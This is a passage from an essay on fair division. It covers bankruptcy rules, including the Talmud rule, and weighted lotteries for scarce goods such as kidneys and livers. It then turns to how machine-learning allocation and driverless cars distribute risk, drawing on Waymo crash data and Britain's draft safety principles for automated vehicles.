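Under the proportional rule, every creditor gets a third of her claim, because 200 is a third of 600. Aumann (2002), in *Game Theory in the Talmud*, gives the usual rationale that the rule treats every dollar of debt the same way. He adds that this is equal treatment of dollars rather than people. The equal-awards rule treats people equally by giving each of them the same amount, unless that would exceed her claim.

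The equal-losses rule divides the missing 400 among the creditors. An equal split would cost each of them 133.3, but the first has a claim of only 100. She therefore gets nothing, and the other two share the remaining loss of 300 equally.

The fourth division comes from the Mishnah, the collection of Jewish law on which the Talmud comments. The passage covers these same three claims and gives figures for three estates but no general rule. The creditors split an estate of 100 equally and an estate of 300 in proportion to their claims, as 50, 100 and 150. The division of 200 into 50, 75 and 75 fits neither pattern, and it puzzled commentators for almost two thousand years. One modern scholar suspected a copying error.

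In 1985 the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler published a rule that produces all three sets of figures. They based it on another passage, in which two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person concedes half the garment, so they dispute only the other half and split that equally. The first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter.

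The same reasoning works for each pair of creditors. With an estate of 200, the first two creditors receive 125 between them. The one with a claim of 100 concedes 25 to the other, and they split the disputed 100 equally, which gives them 50 and 75. The first and third creditors also receive 125 and divide it in the same way. The second and third receive 150, which each of them claims in full, so they get 75 each. Aumann proves that exactly one division follows this rule for every pair, however many creditors there are.

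People can calculate that division without checking the pairs. If the estate is no more than half the total of the claims, everyone gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than half her claim. If the estate is larger, everyone loses the same amount, except that nobody loses more than half her claim.

### What the theorems leave open

Economists compare rules like these by the conditions, called axioms, that each rule satisfies. All four rules hand out the whole estate and treat people with equal claims equally, but they differ on two other axioms.

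A rule is self-dual if it produces the same division whether it is applied to gains or losses. The proportional and Talmud rules are self-dual, but the equal awards and equal losses rules are not.

Composition requires the same result whether the estate arrives in one payment or two. The Talmud rule fails this test. If the creditors divide a first payment of 100, they get 33.3 each and their remaining claims are 66.7, 166.7 and 266.7. A second payment of 100 again gives them 33.3 each. They finish with 66.7 each, whereas a single payment of 200 would give them 50, 75 and 75, so the creditor with the smallest claim gains when the estate arrives in two payments.

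H. P. Young proved in 1988 that only the proportional rule satisfies all four conditions. One of these is composition, and Heilmann and Wintein (2015), in *How to be fairer*, find it hard to see what it has to do with fairness. A rule that violates composition rewards creditors for lobbying about the timing of payments, which is a practical fault but isn't obviously unfair to anybody. Without composition, several rules satisfy the other three conditions, including the Talmud rule.

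The philosopher Curtis tried to derive the proportional rule from the principle that a person sharing out a good should satisfy each claim as far as possible while treating every claim equally. Heilmann and Wintein reply that equal awards and equal losses fit this principle just as well, because treating claims equally could mean meeting the same fraction of each claim, giving each claimant the same amount, or imposing the same loss on each. A theorem can show which rule follows from a set of conditions, but someone still has to argue that those conditions are the right ones. Aumann accepts this about his own work. He was trying to find the method that the Mishnah's author intended, and he says that other methods may each have their own logic.

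The choice of rule may depend on what the numbers stand for. In *The Three Musketeers. Old Solutions to Bankruptcy Problems*, Herrero (2000) compares the rules' axioms to find which real problems each rule suits best. Heilmann and Wintein suggest equal awards where everyone needs some minimum to survive, and equal losses where the claims come from risky investments. For ordinary debts, they see some advantage in the proportional rule, because the other two redistribute money between creditors. If each of the three people above needed at least 50 units to live, equal awards would save them all, while the proportional rule and equal losses would both let the first die.

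All four rules can fail if people need their whole claim to benefit at all, even when the good itself is easy to divide. Suppose 100, 200 and 300 are the doses of a drug that three patients must have to survive. All three would then die under every division in the table. The doctors could instead save the first patient or the second, but not both, and they don't have enough for the third.

O'Neill's random arrival rule shows how a lottery relates to a division. The creditors imagine arriving in a random order, each taking her full claim until the money runs out. Each then receives the average of what she would get over all possible orders, which here is 33.3, 83.3 and 83.3. If the doctors ran such a draw instead of handing out the averages, one patient would live unless the third arrived first and used up all 200 doses without being saved.

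### Chances instead of shares

Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin, but it isn't obvious why. If the kidney would do as much good in either patient, a coin toss does no more good than simply choosing one. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, concludes that a utilitarian approach is inadequate. The economist Peter Diamond had earlier made a similar objection to applying expected utility theory to social choices.

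Broome says that a chance of getting the good gives each patient a "surrogate satisfaction". One natural interpretation is that a chance is a kind of share. Kornhauser and Sager defend a similar view, on which a lottery divides an indivisible good into equal probabilities. If two patients need the same kidney, each patient's share is a 50% chance of getting it.

Peter Stone and Tim Henning object that a chance of a kidney is not part of a kidney. Piller agrees and gives a good reason. Two people who cut a cake in half have nothing left to divide, but if they each take a 50% chance of the cake instead, there is still a whole cake that only one of them will get.

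However, Piller denies that Broome's argument depends on this kind of division. A hospital gives patients chances, and it also gives one of them a kidney. If it tosses a coin, the patients get equal chances, though only one gets the kidney. If it simply picks one of them, it treats them unequally in both respects. The coin toss is therefore fairer, even if a chance is worth nothing to the patient who loses.

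If a chance satisfied a claim, the losing patient would have no claim left, and the hospital could leave her out when another kidney arrived the next day. Piller's account also avoids this awkward result, because the chance partly satisfies only fairness and leaves her claim as strong as before. Vong (2015) offers a different solution in *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, separating a person's claim to the benefit from her claim to a fair procedure.

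### How unequal the chances should be

People with equal claims should get equal chances. When one claim is slightly stronger, Broome thinks the chances should become slightly unequal. Suppose two equally hungry people each have a 50% chance of getting some food. It would be strange if one of them lost his entire chance because he became very slightly less hungry. Anyone who would use lotteries only for exact ties has to say that the smallest difference in the strength of claims matters more than fairness.

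The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to weighted lotteries with a case in which the claims differ much more in strength. One person needs a medicine to save her life, and another needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much, a weighted lottery would give the second person about one chance in a thousand. Hooker sees no reason to take even that risk, and thinks it completely fair to give the medicine to the person with the stronger claim.

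Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, compare a similar pair of cases about kidneys. The patients' chances of survival are 51% and 49% in one case, and 99% and 1% in the other. The table adds a case between them, on the assumption that a patient who doesn't get the kidney dies. The strength of a patient's claim is their chance of surviving with the kidney, and in the weighted draw their chance of getting it is proportional to that strength.

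| Survival with the kidney | Survivors per 100 kidneys, stronger claim always wins | Survivors per 100, weighted draw | Lives lost by drawing | Weaker patient's chance of the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 51 | 50.02 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 75% and 25% | 75 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 25% |
| 99% and 1% | 99 | 98.02 | 0.98 | 1% |

The draw loses exactly as many lives in the first case as in the last, one per hundred kidneys, so the total loss can't explain why a lottery seems reasonable in one and absurd in the other. The difference is that the draw gives the weaker patient a 49% chance in the first case and only a 1% chance in the last. The number of lives lost for each percentage point of that chance rises steadily as the claims become more unequal.

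This fits Piller's defence of Broome, which weighs two kinds of unfairness. Denying a weaker claimant any chance is unfair, but less so the weaker the claim is. Satisfying the weaker claim is also unfair, and more so the stronger the other claim is. In Piller's example, two colleagues have finished a job early, so one of them can go home. If one had worked for nine hours and the other for one, a draw that sent home the one who had done less would be seriously unfair. If they had worked for almost the same time, a draw would be a good way to decide.

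On this interpretation, Broome recommends a lottery only when claims are roughly equal and fairness is important. This answers Hooker but weakens the theory, because the instruction to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength now applies to chances in only some cases, and the theory has no rule for where those cases end. At 51% and 49%, an unweighted coin toss would also lose only one life per hundred kidneys, so the weights hardly matter in the cases where a lottery is most defensible.

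### When a lottery would be wrong

Some fair draws are still wrong because they give up too much benefit. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that the rescuer should save the five. On his view, the one person has a complaint of unfairness, but saving four more lives does enough good to outweigh it.

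A lottery is also the wrong response when nothing is scarce. Piller imagines a lecturer who marks every essay by rolling dice. The lecturer treats all the students the same, so they have no complaint about fairness on Broome's narrow definition. But each student has a claim to have her work read properly, and the lecturer could have satisfied every one of those claims. Jain and colleagues make a related point about criminal trials. Whether defendants deserve punishment doesn't depend on how they compare with other defendants, so a court that decided punishment by drawing lots would wrong them.

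Sometimes the claimants would rather nobody got the good. Two children who can't agree on an outing may prefer staying at home to letting a coin toss decide, and two rival states may feel the same about a prestigious project. Broome's theory can make sense of this preference, since it treats withholding a good from everyone as perfectly fair.

### Whether anyone can measure a claim

Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that nobody can calculate the right weights for most lotteries, and that a draw with the wrong weights is unfair. It is hard to say, for example, how much larger the chance should be for someone who will lose an arm than for someone who will lose a finger.

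Piller replies that measurement is sometimes easy, as with the hours two colleagues have worked. In harder cases there may be no exact answer. Piller would put the chance of saving the arm somewhere between about 75% and 98%, and suggests that the organiser could pick a number from such a range at random and use it in the lottery. But if every number in the range is equally likely, this gives the same chances as a single lottery at 86.5%, so the organiser has still chosen a precise weight.

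A better reply is that the objection applies to every method. Jain and colleagues point out that a utilitarian also has to estimate how much each person would benefit. Someone who gives the good to the stronger claimant needs to know only which claim is stronger, but that can be very hard to tell when the two are close. A mistake about the weights also does least harm in those cases.

Wintein proposes replacing weighted lotteries with apportionment methods, which turn parties' shares of the vote into whole seats in a parliament. This could work well for several identical goods. If two schools have claims in the ratio 60 to 40 and there are three scholarships, a common method gives two to the first school and one to the second. The proposal offers much less when there is only one kidney, because these methods give a single seat to the largest party.

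### Randomising decisions based on machine learning

Jain and colleagues apply Broome's theory to software that ranks people for jobs, benefits or treatment. Such programs normally give places to the people with the highest scores, so the person just below the cut-off gets nothing, however small the gap. Jain and colleagues propose drawing names instead, with each person's chance equal to their score divided by the total score of everyone still in the draw.

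This gives everyone a chance and gives stronger claims larger chances, but the chances aren't strictly proportional to the claims if there is more than one place. With scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and two places, the three people have chances of about 84%, 68% and 49%. Strict proportion would give them 100%, 60% and 40%. Broome's loose sense of "proportion" covers both sets of chances.

Their second argument is that a score is only an estimate, so a program that always follows it will always make the same mistakes about the same people. This reason for a lottery would disappear if predictions became perfect, unlike Broome's, which is that people with equal claims deserve equal chances.

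The mistakes matter more if many organisations use the same software. Jain and colleagues report that over 60% of the hundred largest American companies use the same supplier of hiring tools. Suppose four employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If all four follow the same ranking, 75% of the applicants get no interview. If each employer draws names separately with equal chances, only about 32% get none. Jain and colleagues simulated schemes in which employers drew lots for only some of the places. With more than two employers, one such scheme cut the share of applicants whom everyone rejected by more than 20%, while lowering the quality of the people chosen by 2%.

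They also tested their proposal on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. The aim was to offer help, such as training, to the quarter of people most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. The figures below are the percentage of places that went to people who did stay unemployed that long. Random allocation would give about 44%, the share of everyone in the records who did.

| Type of model | Share of places drawn by lot | No lottery | Lottery where models disagree | Lottery near the cut-off |
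|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

For the middle column of results, the researchers trained 11 versions of each model on different samples of the data. Everyone whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter got a place. A lottery allocated the remaining places among people whom only some versions ranked in the top quarter, and a person's chance rose with the number of versions that did.

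With the random forest, allocating almost a third of the places by lot meant 20 fewer well-directed places in every 10,000. Jain and colleagues argue that even this loss may be partly illusory, since differences between people's scores can be smaller than the errors in them. With the decision tree, however, a lottery near the cut-off led to a loss of four percentage points, so the method of drawing matters a great deal when most of the places depend on it.

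In this test, the longer a person would stay unemployed without help, the stronger their claim to it. When a place goes to someone who would soon have found work, somebody with a stronger claim misses out. The researchers show that this happens rarely, but when it does, it makes the allocation less fair as well as less efficient.

A lottery based on disagreement may also give no chance to members of a group whose needs the training records understate, because all 11 versions may rank them too low. Jain and colleagues also tried an unweighted draw for people unlike most of those in the data. It helps some people whom the models may have misjudged, but in the Swiss test it covered only about 2% of the places.

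They don't think inconsistent human decisions are a good enough substitute for a deliberate lottery. Judges often disagree with each other and with their own earlier rulings, but their biases can still concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

Choosing at random still involves judging claims. Broome's theory supports the language models that chose a random draw in the 2026 kidney study only if habits such as smoking make little or no difference to the strength of a patient's claim. Most of the people in that study may have thought the difference was large.

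### The random draw for donor livers

The British liver scheme has always used a lottery to divide the livers left after the most urgent patients between two lists. The main list is for people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and the other is for people with rarer conditions. Of the 4,910 livers NHS Blood and Transplant counted up to September 2025, the lottery sent 4,419 (90%) to the main list and 491 (10%) to the other. The count excludes livers offered only to children's centres and those from the first wave of the pandemic.

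The 10% is close to what a proportional rule would give if every patient had an equal claim. People with the rarer conditions made up about 7% of the adults who joined the non-urgent list under the scheme, though their share in any full year ranged from 5% to 10%. An offer doesn't guarantee a transplant, because doctors can decline it. Patients on the smaller list received about 8% of the livers accepted for named patients on the two lists.

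The draw lets the agency serve both groups without ranking all the patients on a single scale. But somebody had to choose 10%, and that choice is in effect a judgement about the two groups' claims. If doctors decided that the rarer conditions caused twice as much suffering as they had thought, nothing in the draw would change the percentage.

Chance determines which list is used, but not which patient on it receives the offer. On the main list, the Transplant Benefit Score determines who gets the first offer, and people lower down get one only if those above them decline. In that part of the scheme, stronger claims simply override weaker ones.

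The agency could run a weighted draw there too. In the study of Edinburgh patients, the median score was 1,317 for people aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49. If one patient with each score were waiting for the same liver, a draw in proportion to their scores would give the older patient a 65% chance and the younger 35%. The expected benefit would fall from 1,317 days to about 1,104, a large loss by the formula's own measure. But if the younger patient would live for decades beyond the formula's five-year limit, the draw could produce more years of life than always choosing the older one.

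## Distributing risk before anyone is harmed

Hospitals run short of donor livers all the time, but a driverless car hardly ever has to choose whom to hit. Many engineers therefore think philosophers have picked an unrepresentative problem. They usually object to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The complaint was already familiar when Robohub published *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), whose writer had used a similar case in 2012 to warn engineers against presuming to know the right answer. The headline of Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) summarizes the engineers' view.

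### The rarity objection

A car is forced to choose a victim only if every manoeuvre would hurt somebody, the car predicts this correctly, and it still has enough time and grip to control whom it hits. This combination is unlikely, and a car with that much control can usually stop. If it can't, it was probably driving too fast earlier for what its sensors could detect. Correcting that mistake helps everyone on the road, far more people than the few who would benefit from a better rule for choosing victims.

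Recent data support the objection. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that average human drivers would have had 55 more crashes involving a serious injury or death over the same distance. That is a 95% reduction, so Waymo's cars must have had about three such crashes. Even if all three had involved a choice of victim, which is very unlikely, that would be one choice about every 90 million miles.

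This is a good reason not to spend much engineering effort on forced choices. But cars also distribute danger when nobody is about to crash. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, points out that driving always carries some risk, and that an automated car may have to decide whether to expose its passengers to a small risk to protect other people from an equal or greater one. It makes such decisions through its speed, lane position and distance from the car in front. The trade-off that Tolksdorf and colleagues found in their simulations arose during ordinary merging and turning.

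Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, compare this with a bull bar, a metal frame that some drivers fit to the front of a car, which protects the car but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. Drivers who fit one aren't choosing a victim, but over thousands of crashes the bars shift injuries from people inside cars to people outside them. The European Union restricted rigid bars in 2005. Software that drove ten centimetres closer to cyclists and ten centimetres further from lorries could have a similar effect, and nobody would notice by looking at the car.

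### A cyclist on one side and a lorry on the other

Suppose a driverless car overtakes a cyclist on its left while a lorry travels in the lane to its right. The car can leave the cyclist 1, 1.5 or 2 metres of room. Hitting the cyclist would do 50 points of harm, on a scale where death is 100. Scraping the lorry would do 10 points of harm to the car's only passenger and almost none to the lorry driver. The figures are invented, and the harms are totals for a million such passes.

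| Gap left for the cyclist | Cyclists hit | Lorries hit | Harm to cyclists | Harm to passengers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.4 | 0.5 | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 3.0 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| 2 m | 0.8 | 5.5 | 40 | 55 | 95 |

The total-harm rule leaves the cyclist 1 metre of clearance, maximin leaves 1.5 and the equal-harm rule leaves 2. The cyclist's chance of being hit on any single pass is about one in a million, so it would be odd to call the situation a dilemma. But if a fleet made a million passes every day, choosing the total-harm rule over maximin would mean 146 more cyclists hit each year and about 910 fewer collisions with lorries.

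Often the car should stay behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone. But waiting delays the passenger and may tempt an impatient driver behind to try something more dangerous, and on a busy road the car could trail the cyclist for miles. Someone still has to decide how much delay to impose on some people to reduce the risk to others.

People's opinions of the three gaps might reasonably depend on how they travel. Someone who is overtaken on a bicycle as often as she overtakes in a car faces both kinds of harm, so the 1-metre gap is best for her. Someone who cycles everywhere and never uses a driverless car does best with 2 metres. The total-harm rule would be in everyone's interest if people were overtaken on bicycles as often as they overtook in cars, but many aren't.

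### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known general argument for minimising total harm doesn't need people to change places, or to imagine doing so behind a veil of ignorance. John Harsanyi published it in 1955. Applied to a designer choosing how a car should drive, it has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of risky prospects follows the rules of expected utility. Each outcome has a number, *U*, for how good it is for that person, and a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
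2. The designer's overall ranking follows the same rules, with a number *W* for how good each outcome is for everyone taken together.
3. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, the designer is indifferent between them. If one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, she prefers it.

Harsanyi proved that *W* must then be a weighted sum of the individual numbers, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

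*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ

Real people often violate the first premise, so it is best understood as an account of consistent preferences. The third is hard to reject because it only requires the designer to agree when nobody has reason to object. Surprisingly, these mild conditions exclude maximin and the priority view.

For example, suppose one driving style is certain to cause two people a harm of 6 each, while another has an equal chance of leaving both unhurt or causing both a harm of 10. If people prefer a lower expected harm, both would choose the second style, which has an expected harm of 5 each, and by the third premise the designer must agree. But if she follows the priority view by squaring each person's final harm and adding the results, the first style scores 72 and the second scores 100 on average. She therefore picks the first style, which both people like less.

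She could instead square each person's expected harm, which gives scores of 72 and 50 and so the right answer. But this breaks the second premise, under which a gamble between two equally good outcomes can be neither better nor worse than those outcomes. If a harm of 60 must fall on either Ann or Ben, giving it to either one scores 3,600, while tossing a coin gives each of them an expected harm of 30 and scores only 1,800.

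A designer who accepts all three premises has to use a weighted sum, but the theorem doesn't fix the weights. It allows a weight of 3 for passengers and 1 for cyclists. Equal weights require both a further premise that everyone counts the same and a common scale for comparing one person's harm with another's. Amartya Sen objected that numbers representing people's attitudes to gambles may not measure how well off they are. If they don't, someone could accept the theorem and still give extra weight to the worst off.

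### Diamond's counterexample

Peter Diamond replied to Harsanyi in 1967 with a case like the one of the two patients who need the same kidney. Ann and Ben have equal claims to an indivisible good, which can go to Ann for certain or to the winner of a coin toss. Total expected welfare is the same either way, so a designer who maximises it has no reason to prefer the toss. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a chance. He rejected the second premise and accepted the other two.

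Broome responds by describing the outcomes more fully. Ben losing after a fair draw is different from Ben losing because nobody considered him, and if unfair treatment is itself bad for Ben, the two options no longer have equal totals. This saves the theorem, but a designer then can't calculate total welfare until she has decided what is fair.

Diamond's view has an awkward consequence of its own. Suppose the coin lands in Ann's favour. The designer must again choose between giving Ann the good for certain and tossing a coin, and the same reasoning seems to recommend another toss. The economist Mark Machina answered that the designer should honour the first toss, since Ben has already had his chance. People find this easy, but engineers would have to program a car to do it, because a car that drew lots again every time it updated its plan might swerve back and forth.

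Ties matter in practice because software has to break them somehow. A planner that finds two positions equally good may take the first on its list. If that is always the one nearer the kerb, people near the kerb bear the extra risk every time, and in Britain those people are often cyclists. Minimising total expected harm gives no reason to change this. For anyone who agrees with Diamond, varying the choice would be an easy improvement.

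### One certain death, or a small risk to a thousand people

Contractualists compare individual complaints instead of adding them up, so they have to say what a person at risk can complain about. On the ex ante view, the strength of a person's complaint is the size of the harm multiplied by their chance of suffering it. On the ex post view, the person who is eventually hurt has a complaint about the whole harm, even if nobody could have identified them in advance. Sophia Reibetanz defended an ex post view in 1998, arguing that what matters is knowing that somebody will be harmed.

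| Option | Expected deaths | Each person's risk | Strongest ex ante complaint | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named person dies | 1 | 100% | 100 | 0% |
| One of 1,000 people dies, chosen at random | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0% |
| 1,000 people face separate risks | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 people face separate risks | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 | Almost 0% |

On the total-harm rule, the first three options are equally bad. On the ex ante view, the second and third are much better than the first because under them nobody has to bear the whole burden from the start, and most people would probably agree. On the ex post view, the first two are equally bad because one person loses their life in both.

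In the last row, about 1,000 people die, but nobody's ex ante complaint is larger than 0.1. A simple ex ante view would therefore favor this option over the death of one named person. Limited aggregation wouldn't change that, because a claim of 0.1 is far too weak to count against one of 100. A government that followed this view consistently would spend its whole road-safety budget on rescuing one trapped driver, even when the same money could buy barriers that save hundreds of people later.

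Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a permanent limp. Another gives every child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Frick prefers the second vaccine, even though about 1,000 children will die, because it is the better gamble for each child. If doctors knew which 1,000 children the second would fail to protect, he would choose the first.

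An ex post contractualist compares a death with a limp and chooses the first vaccine in both cases. Frick objects that this reasoning would rule out many useful activities that are bound to kill somebody eventually. The overtaking example supports him. Over enough passes, some cyclist gets hit whether the car leaves 1 metre or 2, so the worst individual harm is 50 in each row. Unless ex post contractualists also count how many people are hit, they can't distinguish between the three gaps, and they object to all of them if the alternative is never to overtake.

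Frick accepts that contractualism is only part of morality, so a large enough difference in numbers can outweigh individual complaints. This deals with the last row of the table, but someone must still decide how large the difference has to be. Barbara Fried and other critics object more broadly that discounting harms by their probability makes contractualism work much like the cost-benefit analysis it was supposed to replace.

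Frick also requires each stage of a plan to be justifiable to the people it affects. A lottery that selects one citizen for a painful medical experiment might give everybody good prospects, but at the second stage doctors have to hurt an identifiable person. A rule for forced choices seems to have a stage like this, when the car has located a particular pedestrian and steers towards her, whereas a rule to leave cyclists 1.5 metres does not. So there may be good reason for stricter rules about aiming a car at someone than about its ordinary position on the road.

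Another problem for the ex ante view is that complaints depend on what people know. Suppose a fleet causes one expected death a year in a town of 100,000. If the risk is spread evenly, each resident faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed that year. But if the cars' sensors often miss wheelchairs, and all the danger falls on 100 wheelchair users, each of them faces a 1 in 100 chance. The company could make the complaints appear small by not testing how well its sensors detect wheelchairs. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that people responding to a British call for evidence raised similar worries about wheelchair users, people with guide dogs, and children, who are harder to detect because they are short.

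The best version of the view would use the risks that a reasonable investigation would reveal. Even then, a contractualist has to choose a point of view, because the test of reasonable objection that Porter and colleagues use doesn't specify whether the objector is someone facing a small risk before the launch or someone in hospital afterwards.

### Why total safety figures leave distribution open

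Safety targets normally concern totals. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, cites a long list of authors who expect automated vehicles to reduce injuries and deaths significantly. The German ethics commission went further and made a reduction in harm a condition for licensing them. Two fleets could meet such a condition equally well and treat people very differently. These figures are invented:

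| Injuries a year | People in cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| Fleet 1 | 24 | 10 | 6 | 40 |
| Fleet 2 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 40 |

Both fleets cut injuries by 60%. Fleet 1 does this for every group, while fleet 2 makes cycling more dangerous than it was before.

Waymo's record looks much more like fleet 1's. The company compares its crash count with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets in the same areas, excluding freeways. It counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault.

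| Crashes with an injury, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All injury crashes | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

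People outside cars have clearly benefited, and no group in the table has suffered extra injuries as a result. The differences between pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists may not mean much because the numbers are small. Location made a bigger difference, with a fall of 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

Rear-end collisions improved least. They make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but almost half of Waymo's. Readers can't tell from the figures who was hurt, because Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved. It chose this measure to avoid concentrating on its own passengers, and American regulators don't collect data on how many people are hurt at each level of severity. In a post about the same results, Waymo (2026) assumes at least one injured person per crash.

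Judging by airbag deployments, Waymo's cars have made serious impacts rarer for everybody but seem to have helped their own occupants much more. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car fell by 95%, from 1.06 to 0.05 per million miles. Crashes that set one off in any vehicle fell from 1.61 to 0.29. Subtracting the first pair of figures from the second gives crashes in which only other people's airbags went off, and these fell by just over half, from about 0.55 to 0.24.

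That may be fair. A driver who runs into the back of another car sets off his own airbag more often than the other driver's, and he may well have been following too closely. But some of these collisions might depend on how the front car brakes. Braking more gently with a tailgater behind would help the tailgater and slightly increase the danger to anyone ahead. Waymo's engineers have to settle that trade-off in the software, and a total of 841 injury crashes avoided doesn't show how they did it.

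### The British safety standard

In Britain, section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads in Great Britain are safer with them than without them. Ministers can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until a statement has taken effect.

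Both aims concern overall levels of safety, and fleet 2 could satisfy them. In 2024 the government seemed to recognise the gap. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS, 2024) reported that, in official notes published with the bill, the government promised a principle of equality and fairness so that the new vehicles would not adversely affect vulnerable road users. When the department later asked for views on such a principle, 85% of the 59 people and organisations who answered supported including one, though no disability group responded. Many also wanted safety to improve for every type of road user, not just on average, and several asked for incident data broken down by type.

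The Department for Transport published a draft statement of ten principles in June 2026. The sixth comes closest to specifying who may bear the remaining risk. Under it, vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes seeking to minimise risk to their occupants and other road users while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". The seventh calls for particular care around those most at risk in a collision, such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people.

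This limits how risk may be distributed, which the Act does not. But the limit is weaker than the promise of 2024 and the department's commentary on the draft, which states that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The draft allows a group's risk to rise as long as the rise isn't disproportionate, and it doesn't specify what the rise should be in proportion to. Fleet 2 injures five more cyclists a year, which might pass as proportionate to the 60 fewer injuries overall but would not be proportionate to what the cyclists themselves gain, which is nothing.

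The principle also protects groups rather than individuals, and it covers increases in risk but not how improvements are divided. A fleet that left cyclists as unsafe as before and gave all the benefit to car passengers would seem to comply with this part of the principle, but not to deliver an improvement "for all". If a risk arises, the vehicle should "seek to minimise the potential for harm", which is consistent with both the total-harm rule and maximin.

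The first principle offers more specific help indirectly, by requiring vehicles to follow the Highway Code. The code advises drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking at up to 30 miles an hour, and gives the most responsibility to people whose vehicles can do the most harm. In the overtaking example, the 1.5-metre minimum excludes the 1-metre gap that the total-harm rule selected, but a car could still leave either 1.5 metres or 2.

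The department decided against a numerical target. Trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results, and crash figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. There is also no obvious number to compare them with. Waymo's 82% is a comparison with average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and the British standard is higher than average driving. Waymo has modelled an attentive, sober driver, but it can't calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody knows how many miles attentive, sober people drive.

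The department also left explainability, a familiar structural principle, out of the draft, arguing that other parts of the regulations should deal with it. The draft does include a distributive principle, though a vague one. It was still the latest version in late 2026. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the government would present a final text in 2027, which both Houses must approve before it can take effect.

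## Whether a fair procedure can settle the matter

Britain's draft safety principles don't specify how much risk a cyclist may bear for a passenger's benefit, but the government published the draft and needs Parliament's approval for the final text. A defender of structural ethics can argue that nobody is entitled to more than this kind of public procedure. Every distributive rule has serious critics. The total-harm rule can put all the danger on one person, maximin can sacrifice four people for one, and limited aggregation can reverse its verdict when equal claims are added to both sides.

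Philosophers have argued about these rules for decades without agreeing. A carmaker that picks maximin because its engineers find Rawls convincing is imposing one side's opinion on everyone who uses the road. People who disagree about fair shares may still agree on a fair way to choose a rule, with published reasons, a chance to object and someone who must answer for the decision. On this view, transparency and accountability are most of what justice can require here.

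The philosopher Norman Daniels makes this case for health care in *Accountability for reasonableness* (2000). He says some countries first set up national commissions to state principles for rationing, but the principles proved too general and unclear in practice. He expects reasonable people to keep disagreeing about how much priority the worst off should get and when to add up benefits to different people. The choice between manoeuvres A and B raises the same two questions. Manoeuvre A puts an expected harm of 60 on the pedestrian alone, while B puts 35 on her, 30 on the cyclist and 10 on the passenger.

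### Cakes, trials and coin tosses

How much a fair procedure can achieve depends on whether there is a right answer to find. Rawls distinguished three cases. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in a reference work on his philosophy, illustrates them with a cake, a criminal trial and a lottery.

In perfect procedural justice, people have an independent test of a just outcome and a procedure that is certain to meet it. If one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice, each gets at least half by their own estimate. Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent test, but no procedure can guarantee the result. A trial should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but sometimes fails. Pure procedural justice has no independent test. Whoever wins a properly run lottery wins fairly, because nothing else determines who ought to win.

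No procedure for allocating safety can be perfect in Rawls's sense, which would require it to guarantee a fair result. When one person cuts a cake and the other chooses first, the cutter divides it evenly to avoid being left with the smaller slice, but nobody in a crash gets to choose a position. The nearest equivalent is to have people write the rule without knowing which position they will occupy, and Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what such people would choose.

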